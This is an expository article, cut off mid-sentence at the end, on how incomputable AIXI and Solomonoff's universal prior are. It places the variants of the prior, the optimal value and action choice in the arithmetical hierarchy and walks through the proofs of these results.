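# How incomputable are AIXI and related universal agents?

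## What is AIXI, and how are incomputable things ranked?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it knows nothing about beforehand. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older ideas, Solomonoff induction and reinforcement learning. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by weighing every hypothesis a computer could run, favouring the short ones. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward. AIXI plans ahead over all these hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Researchers treat it as an ideal of general intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, AIXI marks the upper limit of a measure that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

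No computer program can implement AIXI, but some incomputable questions are harder than others. For some, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Others would be unanswerable even with an imaginary machine that could instantly tell whether any ordinary program halts. The arithmetical hierarchy, which the logicians Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed in the 1940s, ranks such questions by how incomputable they are. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) located the agent in this ranking, and Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reworked and extended the results.

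### The agent and its environment

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. For a robot, the actions might be motor movements, the observations camera images, and the reward a number that a human supervisor enters. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that maps each possible history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. In AIXI's setting, the next percept may depend on anything in the history, whereas much of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant to the next one. The environment may also contain traps that the agent can never escape.

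Rewards that go on forever can add up to infinity, so the model discounts them. A discount function gives each step t a weight γₜ ≥ 0, and the weights have a finite sum. Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onward. In geometric discounting, the most common kind, γₜ = γᵗ for a constant γ between 0 and 1, and Γₜ = γᵗ/(1−γ). The weights determine how far ahead planning is useful. Leike defines the ε-effective horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps at any age of the agent. With weights 1/t² and the same ε, it is roughly 99 times the agent's age, so an older agent has to look further ahead. The reward at step k has weight γₖ whatever the current step is, so the agent's preference between two future rewards does not change merely because time passes.

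Leike also assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount function that a program can compute. Under these assumptions, every environment has at least one optimal policy.

An environment ν gives the probability of a sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions, written

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which the agent supplies. Percepts up to step t may not depend on actions after step t. The environment assigns no probability to the actions, so it is not a joint distribution over whole histories.

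An ordinary probability measure passes on all its mass: the probabilities of the possible continuations of a sequence add up to the probability of the sequence. A semimeasure may pass on less. For an environment the condition is

Σₑ ν(e₁…eₜ e ‖ a₁…aₜ a) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

for every next action a, where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e. The shortfall is the probability that no further percept arrives, which Leike and Hutter read informally as the environment ending. Such gaps come from programs that do not halt, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain. Consider a program that prints one percept, then tosses a fair coin before each further percept and falls into an endless silent loop on tails. It loses half its remaining mass at every step. A theory that admits every program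 as a hypothesis has to admit this one too, since no general test can weed out the programs that will one day fall silent.

### The universal mixture

AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below with guesses that only rise towards the true value. Its belief is the universal mixture ξ, a weighted sum of them all:

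ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Every weight w(ν) is positive, and the weights add up to at most 1. The standard choice makes w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν on a fixed universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, so each extra bit halves the weight. A different reference machine gives different program lengths and therefore a different ξ, so strictly there are many AIXIs, one or more for each machine.

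Leike gives an equivalent form of ξ that makes its computability easier to see. In this form, ξ is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that, when they read the actions a₁…aₜ, print output beginning with the percepts e₁…eₜ. We can approximate the sum by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's term once it has printed those percepts. The running total never falls, and it approaches ξ, so ξ is lower semicomputable and is one of the environments in the class. It is not a measure, because some of the programs in the sum stop printing.

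AIXI learns by conditioning on the history. After percepts e₁…eₜ, the weight of ν becomes its prior weight times the probability it gave to those percepts, divided by the sum of these products over all environments in ξ. Suppose there were only two possible environments. Environment A has weight 1/4 and always gives reward 1. Environment B has weight 1/2 and gives reward 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0. A starts with 1/3 of the total weight. After three rewards of 1, the product is 1/4 for A and 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 for B, so A's share rises to 4/5. AIXI does the same calculation with infinitely many environments.

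This kind of learning assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Leike considers this a weak assumption, since current physical theories are computable as far as anyone knows. If the assumption holds, the value that ξ assigns to a policy converges to the policy's true value along the history that the policy produces. The guarantee does not cover actions the agent never tries, so an agent may predict its own rewards perfectly and still follow a poor policy.

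### Value, and three optimal agents

The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is the expected discounted reward from then on:

V^π_ν(h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h].

Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The expectation counts only the rewards that arrive before the environment ends. In the coin-tossing program, the percept at step k arrives with probability 2^(−(k−1)). If each percept carries reward 1 and the weights are γₖ = 2^(−k), the value at the start is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. If the program never stopped, the value would be 1.

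The optimal value V_opt(h) is the highest value any policy can reach after h. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V_opt(h) = maxₐ (1/Γₜ) Σₑ ν(e | ha) · [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V_opt(hae)],

where r is the reward contained in e, and ν(e | ha) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a. Unfolded, this is a tree that alternates between maximising over the agent's actions and averaging over the environment's percepts. The recursion gives V its name, the recursive value. Hutter's original definition used the iterative value W, which counts only the rewards in histories that never stop. The letters follow Leike's thesis. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper has them the other way round, with V for the iterative value and W for the recursive one, so a formula copied from one work into the other changes its meaning.

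A policy is optimal in ν if its value equals V_opt after every history, including histories that the policy itself would never bring about. The literature names three such agents:

- AINU is an optimal policy for any one lower semicomputable environment ν.
- AIXI is an optimal policy for the universal mixture ξ.
- AIMU is an optimal policy for a known computable environment μ that is a measure, and so never stops.

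AIXI and AIMU are both special cases of AINU, AIXI because ξ belongs to the class of lower semicomputable environments. Any upper bound on the difficulty of AINU that holds for all ν therefore applies to AIXI. Results about AIMU do not carry over to AIXI in this way, because ξ is not a measure. AIMU is a useful comparison because it only has to plan, so any difference in difficulty between AIMU and AIXI must come from the mixture and its gaps.

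None of the three definitions specifies a unique policy, because an optimal policy may take either of two actions that have exactly the same value. The choice doesn't affect the reward, but it can be hard to determine that the values are equal.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

The hierarchy ranks sets of natural numbers. Since programs, histories and fractions can all serve as numbers under a suitable code, it ranks yes-or-no questions about them too. The starting point is a computable test, which a program can always carry out in finite time. Harder sets need a search around the test. A set A is Σ⁰ₙ if there is a computable test R such that

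k ∈ A exactly when ∃k₁ ∀k₂ ∃k₃ … R(k, k₁, …, kₙ),

with n quantifiers that alternate between "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀), beginning with "there exists". A set is Π⁰ₙ if it has such a definition beginning with "for all", which is the same as its complement being Σ⁰ₙ. It is Δ⁰ₙ if it has definitions of both kinds. Only alternations count. Two neighbouring quantifiers of the same type merge into one, because a single number can code a pair, and a quantifier with a fixed upper limit costs nothing, because a program can check finitely many cases.

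| Level | Form of the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰₁ | computable test | the number n is prime |
| Σ⁰₁ | ∃ | program p halts |
| Π⁰₁ | ∀ | program p never halts |
| Δ⁰₂ | both ∃∀ and ∀∃ | program p halts and program q does not |
| Σ⁰₂ | ∃∀ | program p halts on only finitely many inputs |
| Π⁰₂ | ∀∃ | program p halts on every input |
| Σ⁰₃ | ∃∀∃ | program p halts on all but finitely many inputs |

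"Program p halts" means that there is a number of steps after which p has halted, and a computer can check whether p has halted after any given number of steps. "Program p halts on every input" means that for every input there is such a number of steps. Allowing finitely many exceptions adds a third quantifier in front: there is a bound such that for every input above it there is such a number of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives similar formulas for the second-level examples.

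At the bottom of the hierarchy, Δ⁰₁ contains exactly the computable sets. For each of these sets, one search can confirm that a number is in the set and another can confirm that it is not, so a program can decide membership by running both in parallel until one succeeds. Σ⁰₁ contains the sets whose members a program can list, though it may never be able to confirm that a given number is not in the set.

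A definition with n quantifiers puts an upper bound on a set's difficulty, and a hardness proof gives a lower bound. A set A is hard for a level if, for every set B at that level, there is a computable function f such that k ∈ B exactly when f(k) ∈ A. For example, given any program p, we can build a new program that ignores its input and runs p. The new program halts on every input exactly when p halts, so a method for deciding whether programs halt on every input would also solve the halting problem. Deciding whether a program halts on every input is therefore Σ⁰₁-hard. This bound is far from tight, because the problem is also Π⁰₂-hard. A set that is hard for a level and also belongs to it is complete for that level. No Σ⁰₁-hard set is computable, but some are Δ⁰₂. Π⁰₂-hardness is a stronger result, because no Π⁰₂-hard set is Δ⁰₂.

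### Halting oracles and Post's theorem

The same levels can also be described with machines instead of formulas. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines in a single step whether any given program halts. By Post's theorem, a set is Σ⁰ₙ exactly when a machine can list its members with the help of an oracle for a complete problem at level Σ⁰ₙ₋₁. For n = 2, a halting oracle is enough. To confirm a statement of the form ∃k₁ ∀k₂ R, the machine tries each k₁ in turn and uses the oracle to determine whether a search for a counterexample k₂ would ever halt. It stops at the first k₁ without a counterexample. By running two such searches in parallel, one for "yes" and one for "no", the machine can decide any Δ⁰₂ set.

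*The arithmetic hierarchy* (Hadzilacos, 2025), course notes from the University of Toronto, builds the hierarchy from oracle machines and proves that it never collapses. A machine with a halting oracle still cannot decide which machines with the same oracle halt. If it could, one could build a machine with that oracle that reads the code of any such machine N and halts exactly when N does not halt on its own code. Run on its own code, the new machine would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is impossible. The same argument works for any oracle, so every level contains sets that no lower level contains.

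### Guesses that converge

The level Δ⁰₂ is special because ordinary programs can still approach it. A set or function is limit computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer. The halting problem is the simplest example. To guess whether a program p halts, a procedure first answers "does not halt" and starts running p. If p halts, the procedure changes its answer to "halts". It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct. However, there is no general way to tell whether "does not halt" is the final answer. It may still be wrong after a billion steps, and no computable rule determines how many steps would be enough.

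If no is coded as 0 and yes as 1, the guesses in this example only increase, so the halting problem is also lower semicomputable, which is a stricter condition. A procedure for deciding whether p halts and q does not may have to change its guess twice, from no to yes when p halts and back to no if q halts later. Limit computability allows any finite number of changes. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer.

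Limit computability and Δ⁰₂ coincide. Given a converging series of guesses, a machine with a halting oracle can check whether the guess will ever change after step 1, then after step 2, and so on, since each check is a question about whether a search halts. Once it finds a step after which the guess never changes, it outputs that guess. Conversely, an ordinary program can imitate the oracle machine by replacing each oracle answer with its current guess at that answer. Any finished computation uses only finitely many oracle answers, so the output is right once those guesses have settled. Above Δ⁰₂, no ordinary program can produce guesses that are sure to converge to the right answer in every case.

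### Levels for values and policies

The hierarchy ranks sets of natural numbers, but probabilities and values are real numbers. Leike and Hutter therefore give a function f the level of the set of all pairs (x, q) for which q is a fraction and f(x) > q. For the optimal value, a pair is in the set if the value after history x exceeds q. If the set is Σ⁰₁, a program can list the fractions below f(x), which is what "lower semicomputable" means.

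At the Δ levels, the definition excludes some functions that can be approximated to any precision. Let f(p) = 2^(−t) if program p halts at step t, and f(p) = 0 if p never halts. A program can find f(p) to any precision by running p for k steps, because if p has not halted by then, f(p) lies between 0 and 2^(−k). But f(p) > 0 exactly when p halts, so the set of pairs (p, q) with f(p) > q is not computable. The problem arises only where q equals f(p). Wyeth and colleagues call functions of this kind estimable because they find "computable" ambiguous. Leike's proofs use approximations that converge, so the sensible reading of "Δ⁰ₙ function" there is a function that a machine with an oracle for the level below can estimate to any precision. For n = 2, these are the limit-computable functions. An agent that has to compare the values of two actions runs into the same problem whenever the values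 are equal.

A deterministic policy is easier to rank because it is a set of history-action pairs, containing (h, a) if the policy takes action a after history h. Leike shows that a policy in Σ⁰ₙ or Π⁰ₙ is also in Δ⁰ₙ. The policy takes a exactly when it takes none of the other actions, of which there are finitely many. Negating a Σ⁰ₙ statement gives a Π⁰ₙ one and vice versa, so either kind of definition yields the other. This is why upper bounds for agents always use a Δ level, while the matching hardness results use a Σ or Π level.

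Most of those upper bounds rest on the fact that if f and g are Δ⁰ₙ functions, then so are f + g, f − g and f · g, and so is f/g if g is never zero. Leike's proof uses approximations to f and g. When these converge, so do their sums and products. The quotient needs more care, because a small error in a denominator close to zero causes a large error in the result. But if g(x) is not zero, its approximations eventually stay away from zero, and the error in the quotient shrinks with the errors in the numerator and denominator.

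Lower semicomputable functions obey no such rule for quotients, and AIXI needs quotients all the time. The probability of the next percept is

ν(e | ha) = ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ e ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁ a) / ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁).

Guesses for the numerator and the denominator both rise, but their ratio can move either way. For example, first guesses of 0.1 and 0.2 give a ratio of 0.5. If the denominator's guess rises to 0.4, the ratio drops to 0.25, and if the numerator's guess then rises to 0.3, the ratio rises to 0.75. The ratio still converges by the arithmetic rule, so the conditional probability is limit computable wherever the history has positive probability, but it need not be lower semicomputable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that conditioning often destroys lower semicomputability, including that of the universal mixture when the agent follows a computable policy.

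## How incomputable is Solomonoff prediction?

AIXI weighs its actions using the conditional probabilities of ξ, so much of the difficulty of prediction carries over to the agent. Prediction is easiest to study on its own, when the agent has only one possible action. The universal mixture then becomes Solomonoff's prior M, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences of symbols and Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) placed M and three variants in the arithmetical hierarchy. The variants differ in how they treat the probability that M loses to programs that stop printing.

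### Four versions of the prior

Imagine feeding the reference machine a series of fair coin tosses as its program. The machine reads the bits one at a time and prints symbols, here 0s and 1s, that it can never erase. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|).

The sum runs over the inputs p that make the machine print x and have no unnecessary bits at the end, and |p| is the length of p. Like ξ, M is only a semimeasure, because some programs stop printing after x, which makes M(x0) + M(x1) smaller than M(x).

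Prediction uses the conditional probability M(xy | x) = M(xy)/M(x), the probability that y follows x. Its accuracy comes from dominance, which means that for every computable measure μ there is a constant w(μ) > 0 such that M(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every string x. Dominance implies that M's predictions converge to those of μ, with probability 1, on the sequences that μ generates. If a sequence is computable, μ can be chosen to give probability 1 to every beginning of it, so M's probability for the correct next symbol converges to 1.

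M could avoid the gaps by mixing only computable measures, but no program can list exactly these measures. The same obstacle prevents a program from listing exactly the functions that halt on every input. Given such a list f₁, f₂, …, one could compute g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, which also halts on every input but differs from every function in the list. If the list may include functions that sometimes fail to halt, the argument fails, because fₙ(n) may have no value. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the step from measures to semimeasures as the same way of enlarging a class so that a program can list it. The larger class also contains a mixture that dominates all its members.

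There are two ways to get rid of the gaps afterwards. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. It starts with M_norm(ε) = 1 for the empty string ε and continues with

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

where a is the next symbol. The ratio between the two possible next symbols stays the same. In terms of the mixture, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* puts it, normalisation uses whatever predictions are available at each step and ignores the hypotheses that no longer yield any.

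The measure mixture M̄ instead counts only programs that print forever:

M̄(x) = lim Σ M(xy) as n → ∞,

where the sum runs over all strings y of length n. A program with finite output contributes nothing once xy is longer than that output. The total M̄(ε) is less than 1, because some programs do stop, but dividing by this constant gives a proper measure, M̄_norm.

Suppose a toy machine prints 0s forever with probability 1/2, prints a single 0 and stops with probability 1/4, and prints 1s forever with probability 1/4. The four versions then give these probabilities:

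| Version | Output begins with 0 | Output begins with 00 | Output begins with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| M_norm | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| M̄ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| M̄_norm | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When M_norm predicts the first symbol, it still includes the program that stops, and only afterwards transfers that program's share to the program that continues. M̄ leaves out the stopping program from the start.

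All four versions still dominate the computable measures. M_norm does because it is never smaller than M. For M̄, the dominance inequality holds at every length n, and a measure's probabilities for the longer strings that extend a given string sum to the probability of that string, so the inequality also holds in the limit. So all four predict computable sources equally well in the long run, and computability is a reason to prefer one over another.

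### The eight levels

Leike and Hutter classify each version twice, once for the probability of a string and once for the conditional probability.

| Version | Plain | Conditional | Their lower bounds hold for |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁, not Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ | every reference machine |
| M_norm | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ | every reference machine |
| M̄ | Π⁰₂, not Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ | one constructed machine |
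| M̄_norm | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ | one constructed machine |

The upper bounds hold for every machine. M is lower semicomputable for the same reason as ξ. The running total of 2^(−|p|) over the programs found to print x approaches M(x) from below. There is no matching approximation from above, because a program that has not yet printed x may still do so later.

The conditional probability is a quotient of two such quantities, and M(x) is never zero, so the arithmetic rule for Δ⁰₂ functions makes it limit computable. We can also write the definition out. Let φ(x, k) be the running total for M(x) after k steps. Then M(xy | x) > q can take either of two forms:

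∀m ∃k: φ(xy, k) > q · φ(x, m)

∃k ∀m: φ(xy, k) > q · φ(x, m).

The ∀∃ form requires that, for every guess at the denominator, some guess at the numerator exceeds q times that guess, while the ∃∀ form requires a single guess at the numerator that exceeds q times every guess at the denominator. The two can disagree only if the conditional probability equals q exactly. Each value of M_norm can be computed from values of M with finitely many sums, products and quotients, so M_norm and its conditional are also limit computable.

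M̄ needs a further quantifier. Ties aside, M̄(x) > q exactly when

∀n ∃k: Σ φ(xy, k) > q,

where the sum again runs over all y of length n. For each n, a long enough computation has to confirm that programs with a total weight above q print at least n symbols after x. This has the same form as "program p halts on every input", the standard example of a Π⁰₂ question. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate the sum for each n to any precision, and as n grows these sums fall towards M̄(x). An ordinary program has no comparable method. However far it has followed the programs that are still printing, some of them may stop soon afterwards.

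The same difficulty appears in practical approximations. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) compares Solomonoff's normalisation with one that yields a measure only up to a fixed length n, and notes that the second has a disadvantage: the probability of a short string depends on n. M̄_norm is the limit of such a rescaling as n grows.

Since M̄ is Π⁰₂, it is also Δ⁰₃, so M̄_norm and both conditionals are Δ⁰₃ by the arithmetic rule at that level. The two conditionals are the same function because the constant M̄(ε) cancels.

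### A sequence that defeats M

To show that M is not computable, Leike and Hutter assume that it is and construct a sequence z₁z₂z₃… that always does what M considers less likely. After z₁…zₜ₋₁, they set zₜ = 0 if M's conditional probability for 1 is greater than 1/2, and zₜ = 1 otherwise. Either way, M gives the symbol that actually comes a probability of at most 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities gives

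M(z₁…zₜ) ≤ 2^(−t).

If M were computable, the sequence would be too. Some computable measure μ would then give every prefix of it probability 1, so dominance would require M(z₁…zₜ) ≥ w(μ) for all t. This is impossible, because w(μ) is a fixed positive number and the upper bound on M(z₁…zₜ), 2^(−t), shrinks to zero.

If a program for M existed and the resulting description of μ had 1,000 bits, μ would have a weight of 2^(−1000), so the probability M assigns to the sequence could never fall below 2^(−1000). But after 1,001 symbols that probability could be at most 2^(−1001), which is a contradiction. The argument also works if a program can only estimate M to any chosen precision and cannot decide whether a value is exactly 1/2. With estimates accurate to within 1/8, each chosen symbol has a probability of at most 5/8, and (5/8)^t still goes to zero. Hilary Putnam used a construction of this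 type in 1963 to argue against a computable universal learner, and an environment built on the same principle defeats any computable version of AIXI.

The sequence rules out a computable M_norm in the same way. It follows that M_norm is also neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so M_norm(x) equals 1 minus the total probability of the other strings of the same length. If a program could approximate all these values from below, it could also approximate M_norm(x) from above, and the two approximations together would make M_norm computable. This argument does not apply to M because M's probabilities do not add up to a known total.

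### Why predictions are harder than probabilities

M(x) is lower semicomputable, but M's predictions, which are conditional probabilities, are not. Leike and Hutter proved this in 2015, and Sterkenburg later found a much shorter proof. The shorter proof assumes, for contradiction, that a program can approximate the conditional probabilities from below. If M's probability for the next symbol is greater than 1/2, the program's estimate will eventually exceed 1/2 too.

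Sterkenburg uses this to build a sequence in stages:

1. Consider the strings of 1s of every length, and search in parallel for one after which M gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2. The search must succeed, because the endless string of 1s is computable and M's predictions converge on it.
2. When the search finds such a string, add a 0 to it. M gave this 0 a probability below 1/2.
3. Search again for a number of further 1s after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This search succeeds too, because what has been written so far, followed by 1s forever, is still a computable sequence.
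4. Add another 0, and continue in the same way.

The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which had a probability below 1/2 under M. But on a computable sequence, M's probability for the correct symbol must converge to 1, so the assumption is false.

The proof requires the confirmations to be final. With the real M, a program can only produce guesses that converge. A guess above 1/2 may later fall below it, so a 0 added because of that guess may not be a surprise. The argument therefore does not rule out limit computability. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that a limit-computable approximation need not even get closer to the true value at each step.

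Leike and Hutter's original proof is longer and relies on a weakness of M. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that there is a sequence in which every second symbol copies the one before it, but M's probabilities for the copies do not converge to 1. The copying rule is trivial, but the other symbols are not computable, so the usual convergence guarantee does not apply. If conditional M were lower semicomputable, one could define a lower semicomputable semimeasure that follows M on the symbols in odd positions and predicts every copy with certainty. M would have to dominate this semimeasure, which would force M's probabilities for the copies to converge to 1, contradicting the 2011 result.

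Conditional M cannot be Π⁰₁ either. If it were, M would also be Π⁰₁, because M(ε) = 1 and so the conditional probability of x after the empty string is M(x). Since M is Σ⁰₁, it would then be computable, which it is not.

Normalisation therefore makes prediction no less computable. The conditionals of M and M_norm are both Δ⁰₂ and no lower. Normalisation does raise the level of the plain probabilities, from Σ⁰₁ to Δ⁰₂. M is also one of the lower semicomputable semimeasures that it mixes, but M_norm is not. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts a limit-computable measure should not mix all the limit-computable measures instead. One answer is that the new mixture would not be limit computable. If it were, a machine with a halting oracle could construct a sequence that it predicts badly, just as an ordinary program could if M were computable. Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens at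 every level of the hierarchy.

### A machine that makes M̄ hard

For M̄, the proof has to show that even converging guesses are impossible. Leike and Hutter do this by building a reference machine whose probabilities contain the answers to a problem that is too hard for such guesses. They take a set A of numbers that is Π⁰₂ but not Δ⁰₂. For instance, A could contain the code numbers of the programs that halt on every input. Membership has the form

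n ∈ A exactly when ∀k ∃i S(n, k, i),

where S is a computable test. For each n, a program pₙ first prints n + 1 ones followed by a zero. It then searches for an i that passes the test for k = 0. If it finds one, it prints another 0 and moves on to k = 1, and so on. If n is in A, every search succeeds and pₙ prints forever. If not, some search never ends, and pₙ falls silent after finitely many symbols.

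The new machine U′ runs pₙ when its input begins with n + 1 ones and a zero. When its input begins with 00, it runs the old reference machine U on the remaining bits. When its input begins with 01, it does the same but swaps 0s and 1s in the output. U′ is universal because it can run everything that U can.

The swapped copy is there to cancel the unknown contribution of U. Write x for the string of n + 1 ones and a zero, and x′ for its mirror image, n + 1 zeros and a one. The two copies of U together contribute equally to x and x′. Only pₙ breaks the symmetry. Its input has n + 2 bits, so

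M̄(x) − M̄(x′) = 2^(−(n+2)) if n ∈ A, and 0 otherwise.

If M̄ were limit computable, a program could produce guesses that converge to this difference and compare each one with 2^(−(n+3)), which is halfway between the two possible values. The result of the comparison would eventually stop changing and show whether n is in A. A would then be in Δ⁰₂, but A was chosen to lie outside Δ⁰₂.

Dividing by M̄(ε), which is less than 1, makes the difference larger, so M̄_norm is not limit computable for U′ either. Because M̄_norm is a measure, the argument that showed M_norm is in neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁ also shows, one level up, that M̄_norm is in neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂. The same holds for the conditional of M̄, because conditioning on the empty string gives M̄_norm.

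### Does the choice of machine matter?

The proof for U′ does not cover other reference machines, where a contribution from the rest of the machine might hide the answers about A. Leike and Hutter expect the lower bounds for M̄ and M̄_norm to hold for every universal machine, but list this as an open question. Leike's 2016 thesis keeps the restriction to specific machines.

For every reference machine, M̄ is not limit-computable, because no algorithm can produce guesses that converge to M̄(ε), its value at the empty string. This value is the probability that the machine produces infinite output. *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* (Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter, 2016) proves that this probability is 2-random for every universal machine of the kind that defines M. A number is 2-random if it passes every Martin-Löf test (a standard type of statistical test) that a machine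 with a halting oracle can carry out. A limit-computable number fails such a test, because a machine with a halting oracle can enclose it in ever smaller intervals.

The proof deals directly with the contribution that Leike and Hutter had to cancel. Barmpalias and colleagues first construct a machine N that prints forever with a 2-random probability. Any universal machine U can imitate N after reading some fixed code of c bits, so

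P(U prints forever) = 2^(−c) · P(N prints forever) + the contribution of all other inputs.

With a halting oracle, one can approximate both terms from above. Demuth's 1975 theorem, relativized to this oracle, implies that the sum of two such numbers is 2-random if one of them is. The other inputs therefore cannot cancel the randomness that N contributes.

This result requires that U can run every machine after reading a fixed code for it, as U′ can. Some looser definitions of universality require only that programs be as short as possible up to a constant. Barmpalias and colleagues recall that under such a definition even a halting probability, normally a random number, can be a simple fraction.

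The theorem does not settle the question for M̄_norm, whose value at the empty string is always 1. Dividing one value by another can remove their randomness. For example, a machine can use its first input bit to choose between running U normally and running it with 0s and 1s swapped. This machine is universal, and M̄(0) and M̄(1) are equal by symmetry. Each is half of M̄(ε), so both are 2-random, but M̄_norm(0) is exactly 1/2. A proof for every machine would have to show that the difficulty lies in the values for longer strings. Without such a proof, the lower bounds for M̄_norm and for the conditional of M̄ are known only for the constructed machine.

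Even where the level is the same for every machine, the probabilities can contain different information. The halting probability of one universal machine is enough to compute that of any other. But Barmpalias and colleagues show that for some pairs of universal machines, neither machine's probability of infinite output can be computed from the other's. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) describes the same dependence on the choice of machine for other properties that take two quantifiers to define.

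## Where does exact AIXI sit in the hierarchy?

At every step, exact AIXI must find an action with the highest value under ξ. With the recursive value V, the values are limit computable, like Solomonoff's predictions. Choosing between actions can be harder, because two actions may have exactly the same value, and approximating the values can never confirm a tie. This puts AIXI in Δ⁰₃, one level above limit computable (Δ⁰₂). AIXI is not computable on any reference machine, but whether it is limit computable depends on how its mixture produces ties.

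### The optimal value is limit computable

Suppose the agent plans only up to some step m, and leave out the division by the probability of the history. The Bellman equation then becomes

N_m(h) = maxₐ Σₑ [γₜ r · ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ e ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁ a) + N_m(hae)],

where N_m is 0 for histories that already contain m steps. The optimal value is the limit of these quantities, divided by the remaining discount weight and the probability of the history:

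V_opt(h) = lim N_m(h) / (Γₜ · ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁)) as m → ∞.

For a fixed m, the planning tree is finite. A program can approximate each probability in it from below, and the estimate of N_m(h) rises with these approximations, because sums, maxima and products with non-negative rewards never decrease when their inputs increase. N_m(h) also never falls as m grows, since a longer horizon can only add reward. In the coin-tossing program from the first section, which pays reward 1 with each percept, N₁, N₂ and N₃ at the start are 1/2, 5/8 and 21/32, and the sequence converges to 2/3. A program can therefore extend the horizon and refine the probabilities at the same time, and its estimates of the whole numerator never fall.

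The denominator is also lower semicomputable, so V_opt is a quotient of two lower semicomputable quantities. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) use the arithmetic rule for Δ⁰₂ functions to conclude that V_opt is limit computable for every lower semicomputable environment. The rule requires a denominator that is never zero, and the universal mixture meets this condition because every finite list of percepts has a program that prints it.

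This argument depends on rewards being non-negative. If later rewards could be negative, a longer horizon might lower the numerator, and an estimate based on the first m steps would no longer be a lower bound. Adding a constant to all rewards does not solve the problem, because it can change which policy is best. Suppose one action leads to a reward of −1/2 at every step and another ends the environment, which counts as zero reward from then on. Ending the environment is better. After adding 1 to every reward, the first action leads to 1/2 at every step while ending still counts as zero, so the first action is better. Leike and Hutter note that such shifts are harmless only in environments that are measures, which never end.

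### Choosing the best action costs one more level

Let V(hα) be the optimal value if the agent takes action α after history h and then acts optimally. V(hα) and V(hβ) have the same denominator, so the agent can compare them by their numerators alone, and a program can approximate both numerators from below. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point, that an agent that has seen a history can maximise value without dividing by the history's probability.

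Even so, the comparison is not a simple search. Rising guesses can confirm that α's numerator exceeds some fraction q, but no finite number of guesses can confirm that β's numerator will stay at or below q. The two possible comparisons therefore have different forms:

- V(hα) > V(hβ) means that there is a fraction q which some guess for α exceeds and no guess for β ever exceeds. This is an ∃∀ statement, so it is Σ⁰₂.
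- V(hα) ≥ V(hβ) means that whenever a guess for β exceeds a fraction q, some guess for α exceeds q too. This is a ∀∃ statement, so it is Π⁰₂.

If the values differ, a program can still find the better action in the limit. For example, if they are 0.7 and 0.6, the program's choice stops changing once both estimates stay within 0.04 of the true values, because the better action then always has the higher estimate. If both values are 0.7, however, a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may switch between them forever, although either would be fine. No finite precision can confirm a tie, since a tiny difference might still appear later.

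To define a single policy, Leike and Hutter rank the actions in a fixed order and let the agent take the highest-ranked one among the best. The policy takes action a after h exactly when

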